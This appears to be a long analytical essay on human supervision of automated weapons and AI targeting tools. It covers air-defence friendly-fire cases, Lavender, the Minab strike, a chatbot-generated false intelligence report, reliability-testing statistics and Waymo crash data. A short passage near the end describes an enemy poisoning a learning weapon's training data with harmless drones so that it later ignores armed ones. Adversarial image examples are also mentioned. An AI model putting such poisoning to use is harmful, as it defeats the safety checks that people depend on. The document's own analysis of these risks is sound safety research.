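*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as the battery crew's task does.

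The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. For example, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Presumably people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

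These experiments support the claim that adding a person can make a system less accurate, but they don't show whether that is true of the battery. Most of them let the person change the answer in either direction, whereas a weapon's designers can let the person block attacks but not start them. Accuracy scores also tend to weigh all errors equally, while a commander may accept several wrongly blocked shots to save one airliner.

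Few published experiments seem to use serving soldiers as subjects. Much of what we know about how soldiers supervise machines comes from accident inquiries.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The software of a US Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing the two airmen aboard, Kevin Main and David Williams.

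The British board of inquiry, whose report the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes. The software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their speed and flight path, and its criteria covered many types from around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had. A descending jet could meet those criteria. The Tornado did not answer the battery's coded identification signal, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had lost power. The battery could have used a simpler code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery.

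The inquiry considered the crew fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had taught them little about spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

A day or two later, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a hostile radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

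On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the software showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018), drawing on an interview with John Hawley, a US Army psychologist. After the loss of the Tornado, the crew had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the false track appeared to be heading for them, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" so that they could fire if necessary. But the software was in automatic mode and fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

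The officer believed that the crew still had a decision to make. They were on the loop in theory, but for those seconds nobody understood what would happen if they did nothing.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged in a January 2005 report that the Patriot had done well against its intended targets. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But the coalition also flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties. At the invented battery's error rate, those flights would generate 410 wrong hostile marks, about 46 for each real missile. The actual Patriots made far fewer errors, but when many batteries observe so many friendly aircraft, even a very unlikely error will eventually happen.

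The board criticised the poor performance of the identification equipment, the weak links between batteries, and largely automatic operation that suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly jets. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

After the accidents, the Army asked Hawley, who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, to study its operators. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blamed engineers for automating one function after another without working out what job this left for the operators, and the Army for training crews in routine drills that did not prepare them to question the machine. He argued that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. He also thought the Army had fixed the equipment more readily than the training.

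### Other air-defence systems

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts looked beyond the Patriot, which might just have been a badly run programme, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems from around the world. They argue that as designers automated more functions, operators were left with a small but extremely difficult role. Operators often lack a working understanding of how the system picks targets, lose track of the wider situation, and have too little time to think. The study also examines several shootdowns, including those of Iran Air Flight 655 and the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces destroyed near Tehran in 2020.

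The pattern is plausible, but it comes from published descriptions of the systems and from famous accidents. Accounts of those accidents, like the accident reports on pilots, leave out the errors that operators caught.

Some researchers think the organisation matters more than the machine. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (November 2024), Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, the air-defence system on American cruisers and destroyers. The two systems do similar jobs, but the Navy gave people a larger role and trained them to understand and adjust the automation. The comparison suggested that the Navy's approach was safer.

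On 22 December 2024 the USS *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser escorting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s. The carrier's group had been defending itself against missiles and drones from the Houthi movement in Yemen, and the cruiser's crew mistook a returning jet for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second jet but missed.

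The Navy released its inquiry in December 2025. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. He had lost awareness of the situation, and the team in his control room could not help him regain it. The investigators also blamed faults in the systems that identify and share the positions of friendly aircraft, and noted that the cruiser had spent little time training and operating with the rest of the group.

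The accident shows that giving people a large role is not enough by itself. The equipment that should have identified the jet was unreliable, and the captain was relying on information that came partly from the same equipment, so the human check failed along with the technical one. One accident doesn't refute the case for the Navy's approach, however, since Aegis ships have monitored crowded skies for decades.

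### Lavender in Gaza

Lack of time can explain why an air-defence crew misses a machine's error. Officers who review target lists may have hours or days, unless their commanders want the lists sooner.

Yuval Abraham (2024), writing for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an Israeli system called Lavender that rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. Officers had checked a sample of several hundred and found about 90 per cent of the marks correct. After that, some reviewers spent around 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

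The Israeli military acknowledges that Lavender exists but disputes nearly all the other claims about it. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, that it does not use an AI system to identify militants, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or the approvals. The 37,000 marks, the 10 per cent error rate and the 20-second reviews therefore remain allegations, although several people with direct experience made them.

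If the allegations are true, about 3,700 of the people on the list did not belong there. Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one officer 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male relative with a similar name or a civilian who had inherited a militant's old telephone. A review like this could have a very low *d* even if every officer did it conscientiously.

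### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, also published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives Amnesty International's count of 156 dead and a higher one from Iranian state media.

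Some of the background is not seriously disputed. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrance, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and painted walls. The American database still listed the site as a military facility.

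The rest comes mostly from anonymous officials. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture, unless the image the staff used was less clear.

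Planners entered the site, still with its old label, into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff find, rank and coordinate targets. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and that the site appeared as a recommended target for the first day. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

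Some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though nobody has explained why. If the officials are right, the staff made an omission error like those of Skitka's students, taking the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

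CNN's reporting complicates this account. According to Straight Arrow News, three of CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some of the affected strikes anyway. Two sources said that commanders did this to save time and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. If so, the systems helped detect the errors, and people chose not to act on the warnings.

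Several sources dispute that AI caused the school strike in Minab, Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame humans. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, told Military Times that the missile almost certainly flew to coordinates someone had supplied (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026). The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no public reporting shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

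They are probably right that the original error was human. But the argument for keeping a person in the loop is that the person will catch errors from any source. Here an analyst caught the error years in advance, and no one later in the process corrected it.

Specialists in reducing civilian harm might have taken a fresh look at the site. The Pentagon had built up teams of them after a mistaken drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of them, and Central Command's team went from 10 people to one. No one on that team reviewed the site, though the officials who described this aren't sure a review would have raised doubts. A loss of skill may also have contributed. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, calls targeting a dying career field in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands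 of targets*. He could barely find people for it as early as 2017, but he sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

The military and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It can't correct the official databases, so a wrong label stays there until a person changes it. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new check had caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had missed.

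The new check is an improvement, but it could encourage the habit that officials blamed. Staff expected warnings from Maven even before they had good reason to. Now that they have one, they may look even less carefully at a target when Maven gives no warning.

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Until it does, outsiders cannot say how much Maven contributed to the strike.

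### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, in the spring of 2026, people did catch an error that involved AI. As Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military planned to intercept the ship.

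According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), four of CNN's sources described the plan to intercept the ship, two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that an analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false".

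According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst used AI twice. The chatbot first combined intelligence about the ship's cargo with open sources and intercepted signals, and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then had AI rewrite the findings in the standard format of an intelligence report. Readers usually trust that format because it normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources. In this case, it hid the chatbot's role in the analysis, which would have made them suspicious.

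This account comes entirely from anonymous sources. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to questions. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. One former official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* (2026) thought this made little difference, because the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

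People who favour human control can fairly count this as a success, since officials went back to the source of the claim, as NORAD officers did in 1979, and stopped the operation before anyone boarded. But at least one earlier reader had passed the report on, and officials caught the error very late. One source told CNN that it was not an isolated case, so an unknown number of other false reports may have gone unchecked.

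CNN's sources described no single set of rules for verifying AI output before commanders act on it. Several veteran officials worried that younger analysts scrutinise these tools less because they have grown used to them. Defense One describes a Princeton finding that flattering chatbots can give users false confidence in what they already believe. If an analyst suspects that a cargo is nuclear, a chatbot may agree when it should challenge the suspicion.

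### Scoring the reviewer as a second channel

A human reviewer is a second check, just as a second classifier would be, but a reviewer who sees only the machine's display shares the machine's blind spots.

Suppose the battery's software wrongly marks 100 friendly aircraft as hostile, and an error counts as caught if the reviewer stops the attack in time. A reviewer with separate information, such as an infrared camera and a line to air traffic control, catches 80 of the errors, leaving 20 friendly aircraft under attack. A reviewer who sees only the software's display catches 30, leaving 70 under attack.

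These illustrative figures leave out attacks that the reviewer stops by mistake. Suppose the software also correctly marks 100 real attackers in the same year.

| Reviewer | Friendly aircraft attacked | Real attackers wrongly spared | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | – |
| Has separate information | 20 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Sees only the display and trusts it | 70 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Sees only the display and distrusts it | 10 | 30 | 1.8 |

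The last column comes from *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say "stop". The formula is

sensitivity = *z*(share of wrong marks vetoed) − *z*(share of right marks vetoed)

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the trusting reviewer, *z*(0.30) is −0.52 and *z*(0.01) is −2.33, so the sensitivity is 1.8. A reviewer who vetoed right and wrong marks equally often would score zero.

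The trusting and distrusting reviewers are equally good at telling friendly jets from attackers, but the distrusting one says "stop" far more often. If a commander responds to a friendly-fire accident by ordering the crew to be more sceptical, attacks on friendly aircraft may fall from 70 to 10. The change will look like a success until the next real raid, when the crew will also stop more shots at attackers. Separate information, by contrast, raises reviewers' sensitivity, which is their ability to tell friendly jets from attackers.

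How the reviewers compare depends on how much harm a missed attacker does. If it does as much harm as one attack on a friendly aircraft, the total harm is 22 for the reviewer with separate information, 71 for the trusting one and 40 for the distrusting one, compared with 100 for no reviewer. If each missed attacker does ten times as much harm, the totals for the three reviewers are 40, 80 and 310, so the distrusting reviewer is about three times worse than no reviewer. Distrust would do much less harm in a war like that of 2003, with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

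Testers should also run the test without the reviewer's extra information, to see how much of the 80 depends on that information. Skitka's students mostly followed the machine even though they had accurate gauges in front of them, so a reviewer with an infrared camera may catch only 40.

### What makes a better reviewer

Defenders of human supervision reply that most of these failures involve people who were badly trained, overloaded or uninformed. Experiments support parts of this reply.

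*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reports that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation, but not omission errors, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. A warned operator questions a doubtful recommendation, but has nothing to question when the machine gives no alert. Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error. In a separate experiment, people who expected to justify the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

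Practice on real failures may work better than warnings. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that people who had experienced an aid's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. Some of them still followed a wrong diagnosis, and a few did so even after looking at the evidence that contradicted it.

Limits on workload address the attention problem. Mackworth's volunteers kept up their performance when they alternated half-hour periods of watching and rest, and Parasuraman's subjects caught nearly everything when they had only one task. But limits require more staff. If a proper review of a target takes 30 minutes (an invented figure), 1,000 targets need 500 hours, or more than 60 people working an eight-hour shift. A command with one specialist could review 16 targets a day. A planner who wants 1,000 targets on the first day has to hire reviewers, start months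 earlier or accept that most of the reviews will be nominal.

Displays can show the evidence as well as the conclusion. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) tested 27 pilots on simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. One group had a display that showed where the ice was, another had one that gave instructions, and a third had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, both groups did worse than the pilots with no display, and the pilots who got instructions did worst. For the battery, this favours showing the track's height over time and the missing transponder reply next to the word "hostile", and for a target list, the date of the latest image.

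Asking for the reviewer's opinion first may help further. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and two colleagues made some people decide for themselves before seeing an AI's advice, and made others wait for the advice. These groups relied less on wrong advice than people who got an explanation with it, but they also liked these designs least. The method also takes seconds that the battery may have against a missile flying at 300 metres a second, but not against one flying at 850.

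Supervisors can use planted errors to keep operators alert as well as to measure their performance. Airports do this by inserting images of guns and knives into the X-ray pictures of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. Planting errors makes errors less rare, which Wolfe's results suggest should help people notice them. The simulated tracks that measure the battery crew's baseline could therefore become a permanent part of every shift.

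Operators must not start assuming that every strange track is a test. The tests must also be kept from reaching the launchers, since test data once reached NORAD's live screens.

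## Working out how much testing a claim of equal reliability needs

Suppose a supplier tests the battery's software without a crew on 1,000 friendly aircraft, and it attacks none of them. The supplier claims that the software alone is as reliable as a battery with a trained crew. If the battery with a crew attacks 1 friendly aircraft in 100, the test is strong evidence for the claim. If it attacks 1 in 10,000, the test is very weak evidence, because software that attacked friendly aircraft five times as often would still have a 61 per cent chance of attacking none of the 1,000.

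### The rule of three

If a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

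*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the *rule of three*, a tester needs about 30,000 trials with no wrong attacks to show that the battery attacks fewer than 1 friendly aircraft in 10,000. One wrong attack raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

Good systems often fail this test. Software with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000 is three times better than the claim requires, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. It would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 300,000 to pass nine times out of ten.

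In 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one for every 20,000. To show that a new system does better than that, a tester would need about 61,500 clean sorties, half as many again as the coalition flew. (Many of those aircraft never came near a Patriot, so the rate per aircraft tracked was presumably higher, and fewer trials would be enough to beat it.)

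### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Civil aviation requires much lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Waiting for the first failure would take more than a million years if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 were tested at once.

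Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem, because testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones take longer to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last bug alone.

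Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean run should lead someone to expect. For an observer who knows nothing else about a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing,

chance of another *t* hours without failure = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 9 per cent chance of running another 10,000. By this formula, a system that passed NATO's test by running without a failure for 1.5 times its operating time would have only a 60 per cent chance of getting through its next full operating period.

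An observer with other reasons to trust the system can expect more. But Littlewood and Strigini show that to conclude after a 1,000-hour test that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

### What proof, simulation and experience can add

Engineers reply that they never rely on testing alone. They can also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, run simulations, and point to earlier products built by the same method.

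Littlewood and Strigini thought each of these helps less than people hope. A proof may contain a mistake. It also applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world, so it would not expose the battery's bad transponder rule. If a method has produced a reliable system in all *n* past attempts, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After eight successes, there is still a 1 in 10 chance that the next system falls short. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but not one thousands of times stronger.

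In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the argument and were somewhat more hopeful. Faster computers had made it practical to simulate very long tests, although testers then had to worry more about whether the simulator was accurate and whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Very simple software might also have no faults at all, and proof is good evidence of that. They rejected a single numerical limit for all software, since some safety systems have only a few lines of code and others are enormous. Proof could help more with the battery's short corridor monitor than with its learned classifier, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a radar return hostile.

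Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but can process test inputs quickly. The battery's classifier is somewhat like this, since it labels 10,000 friendly tracks a year but could process 30,000 recorded ones in 50 minutes if each took a tenth of a second. Testers would therefore have enough computing time to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000. They would have more difficulty finding 30,000 different recordings that resemble the next war and establishing what each aircraft really was.

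### Why combat weakens the evidence

The rule of three applies only if the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the weapon. Suppose the classifier classifies 30,000 peacetime tracks without an error. In the war that follows, 2 per cent of friendly tracks come from an allied drone that was not in the test, and the classifier marks 1 in 10 of those as hostile. Even if it makes no other mistakes, its overall error rate is 1 in 500, which is 20 times the limit the test seemed to establish.

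Littlewood and Strigini note that even ordinary software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. Engineers often respond by listing the conditions a system is designed for and promising nothing outside them. But Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe validating such a list as very challenging and an open research question.

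An enemy makes this worse, because an enemy can cause a rare failure deliberately and repeatedly. Suppose that 1 in a million possible flight paths would make the classifier label an attacking drone as friendly. A tester who tries 30,000 paths at random has a 97 per cent chance of missing all of them, but an enemy who finds one can use it for every drone in a raid.

Changes to the software also weaken the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse it could be. If engineers update the battery's software every month, each version handles only about 830 friendly tracks. By the rule of three, a month without errors shows only that the current version's error rate is below about 1 in 280. Earlier months still provide some evidence, since most of the code hasn't changed, but nobody has a good way to calculate how much. Engineers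 can rerun the recorded tracks after each update, but the recordings become less useful once they have adjusted the software to do well on them.

Software that keeps learning in service has no fixed version to test. Homeland Security Newswire notes that certification shows a system met its requirements under particular conditions at a particular time, and that an enemy can manipulate the data a learning system learns from. For example, an enemy could fly harmless drones past the battery every night until the software learned to ignore them, and then send armed ones. It would be safer to let the system collect data in service but change its behaviour only after engineers had retested it.

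### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driving is the only field in which anyone has compared machines with people on a very large scale. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury (about 183 instead of 1,024).

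The company built its human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same areas. It counted only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so the company raised the human figure for injury crashes, using an official estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. It did not adjust the figure for serious crashes. It counted a crash whether or not its own car was to blame.

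This is much better evidence than a collection of impressive rescues. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes its data, and researchers can check its crash counts against reports it must file with the government. Waymo also reports that crashes fell by a similar amount in Atlanta, a new location with its own road layouts and traffic patterns.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober professional. The cars can get information from a remote worker in unusual situations, so the figures don't describe a machine working entirely alone. The figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. If people had one fatal crash every 100 million miles (a round figure for illustration), the cars would have to drive 300 million miles without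 one to show a lower rate by the rule of three.

The averages also combine types of crash that fell by different amounts. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent.

### Errors the cars did not correct

The cars repeated particular mistakes despite their low crash rate. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, and they drove past while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

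People, rather than the cars, noticed this fault. Company staff who monitor the fleet found the first known case in September, and engineers traced the cause in October after such incidents became more common. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes, including one while a student was still in the road. Nobody was hit. The cars had driven many millions of miles before the August release, but those miles provided little evidence about a fault that the release introduced.

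Waymo installed a fix in November 2025. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that a year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it was examining had happened after the fix was installed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

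In another case, a car did detect the danger but failed to recover. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty taxi that detected flood water, possibly too deep to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit. The taxi slowed down but kept going. The company responded the same day by keeping its cars away from roads likely to flood.

Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The other was for cars that did not respond properly to officers directing traffic by hand, and it followed a collision in which something briefly hid the officer from the car. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that by then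 California had barred the cars from its freeways and the company had stopped using freeways nationwide. The safety comparison excludes freeways, so the 95 per cent figure never covered the roads where the closed-lane errors happened.

### What carries over to weapons

Much of the method would work for weapons. An armed force could divide the number of wrong attacks by the number of friendly aircraft tracked, compare the result with human performance in the same kind of airspace, and report each kind of error separately. It would also need people outside the weapon to look for repeated mistakes, as the fleet monitors and school officials did.

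The result itself applies much less well to weapons. Driverless cars don't face an enemy who keeps changing tactics to make them fail. The cars drive millions of miles between one set of figures and the next, but real attacks on a battery are rare. A crash is usually obvious immediately, whereas it may take months to establish who was inside a building attacked in enemy territory, if anyone ever does. A car can also stop in most emergencies, but the battery has no equally safe option.

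The driving figures compare a machine with people who do the whole job themselves. The argument for keeping a person in the loop is that people catch the machine's errors, and driverless miles, however many are recorded, don't directly test whether they do.

### A fair trial for the battery

To test a claim of equal reliability, a tester can give three checkers the same planted errors in a simulator. In the first arm of the trial, only the battery's automatic checks can stop an attack. In the second, the automatic checks are off and a trained crew does the checking. In the third, the crew and the automatic checks work together. All three get the same tracks, the same number of seconds before each shot, and access to the same outside sources, such as air traffic control.

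A separate team should choose the errors and keep them secret from the supplier and the crews. The team should include decoys and the errors that have caused real accidents, in stated proportions. No crew should see the same track twice. Before the trial, the tester should decide how many wrongly stopped shots are acceptable and how much worse than the crew the machine can be and still count as equal. This margin is needed because no test can show that two rates are exactly the same.

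The table gives invented results for 1,000 wrong hostile marks and 1,000 real attackers.

| | Automatic checks alone | Crew alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks noticed | 520 | 600 | 760 |
| Wrong attacks stopped in time | 500 | 400 | 620 |
| Friendly aircraft still attacked | 500 | 600 | 380 |
| Shots at real attackers wrongly stopped | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Typical time to stop a wrong attack | 1 second | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |

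The crew notices more errors than the automatic checks do, but stops fewer attacks on friendly aircraft because it takes longer. Adding the crew to the automatic checks saves another 120 friendly aircraft and lets through another 10 attackers. If the battery meets as many real attackers as wrong marks, adding the crew is worthwhile unless a missed attacker does more than 12 times as much harm as an attack on a friendly aircraft. The crew and the automatic checks tend to miss the same errors, so using both leaves 380 friendly aircraft under attack, compared with 300 if their misses were independent.

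With 1,000 errors in each arm, the gap between 500 and 400 is 10 percentage points, which is far too large to be luck because chance alone would usually move it by no more than about 4 points. With 100 errors in each arm, chance could move the gap by about 14 points, so a result of 50 against 40 could be luck.

Showing the crews 1,000 errors would take 100,000 tracks if 1 friendly track in 100 is wrong, as in normal service. That is ten years' work for one battery. Twenty batteries would need six months for each of the two arms that use a crew. The tester could save time by making errors more common, but Wolfe's results suggest that this would make the crews look better than they are. The automatic checks don't have this problem and can run through the recordings in a few hours.

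The trial measures only how well each checker handles errors. To find out how often the software makes them, the tester still needs a large sample of ordinary tracks and the rule of three. Like fault injection, the trial can't cover errors that nobody has thought of.

### Public evidence about real weapons

The best-known public records of military systems each supply only part of such a trial. The F-16's ground-avoidance system made 1,670 clean recoveries in test flights. By the rule of three, that puts its failure rate below about 1 in 560, provided the recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies. But those flights did not test pilots on the same dives. The Patriot's 2003 record covers software and crews working together, so it cannot show how either would have done alone. In Colin Holbrook's drone experiment, the robot gave advice at random, so the results could not show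 how a good machine compares with a person.

The robotics professor Missy Cummings wrote in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that nobody had solved the problem of certifying that an autonomous system outperforms people at a complex safety-critical task, whether military or civilian. The driving data have since provided part of an answer for cars. Armed forces may have run comparable trials on weapons and kept the results secret, because a list of the errors a battery misses would be very useful to an enemy.

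## Deciding which decisions need a person

In the invented trial, adding a crew to the battery's automatic checks saved 120 friendly aircraft and let through 10 more attackers. That result could help a commander decide about one battery, but governments want rules for many kinds of weapon, and nobody has published such a trial for any of them. Evidence could settle some arguments about those rules, because they depend on how often people and machines make errors, but other arguments would still apply even if the machine never made an error.

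### How often one flaw can repeat

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, accepts that a machine may do better than people in normal conditions, but he values the person for limiting the damage in abnormal ones. An operator who must approve each attack can refuse the next one. Without that operator, a faulty weapon can keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software may be doing the same. Scharre uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a system could do before anyone corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes.

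Suppose an army sends 50 loitering munitions over a district, and their software mistakes a common delivery van for a military truck. If nobody can intervene, all 50 may hit vans. Now suppose one operator approves the attacks one at a time, has a 40 per cent chance of spotting the error each time, and grounds the remaining munitions after spotting it once. The average number of vans hit is

chance of missing ÷ chance of catching = 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5

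This operator misses most of the errors they see and still prevents 97 per cent of the harm.

The calculation assumes that the operator has an independent chance of catching the error each time. But if the van looks like a truck to the operator too, they may miss it every time for the same reason. If 60 per cent of such flaws fool the operator every time, and the operator spots the rest on the first look, the average is 0.6 × 50 = 30 vans. The average is also 30 if 50 operators each approve one attack at the same moment, because nobody has time to warn the others.

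An army can also limit how often an error is repeated without having a person approve each attack. The software could release three munitions and hold back the other 47 until someone has looked at pictures of what the first three hit. As long as that person can recognise a burnt-out van, the flaw destroys only three vans. Scharre's argument therefore strongly supports having a person interrupt a series of attacks, but it does not always require a person to approve each one.

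### Errors that a person would not make

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini want people to do more than interrupt, and to act as a "fail-safe actor" who handles the situations that engineered safeguards can't. They point out that a machine that does better than soldiers on average may still do worse in particular situations. In the 2010s, for example, researchers made image classifiers mistake school buses for ostriches and a turtle for a rifle, errors that a human operator would easily have caught.

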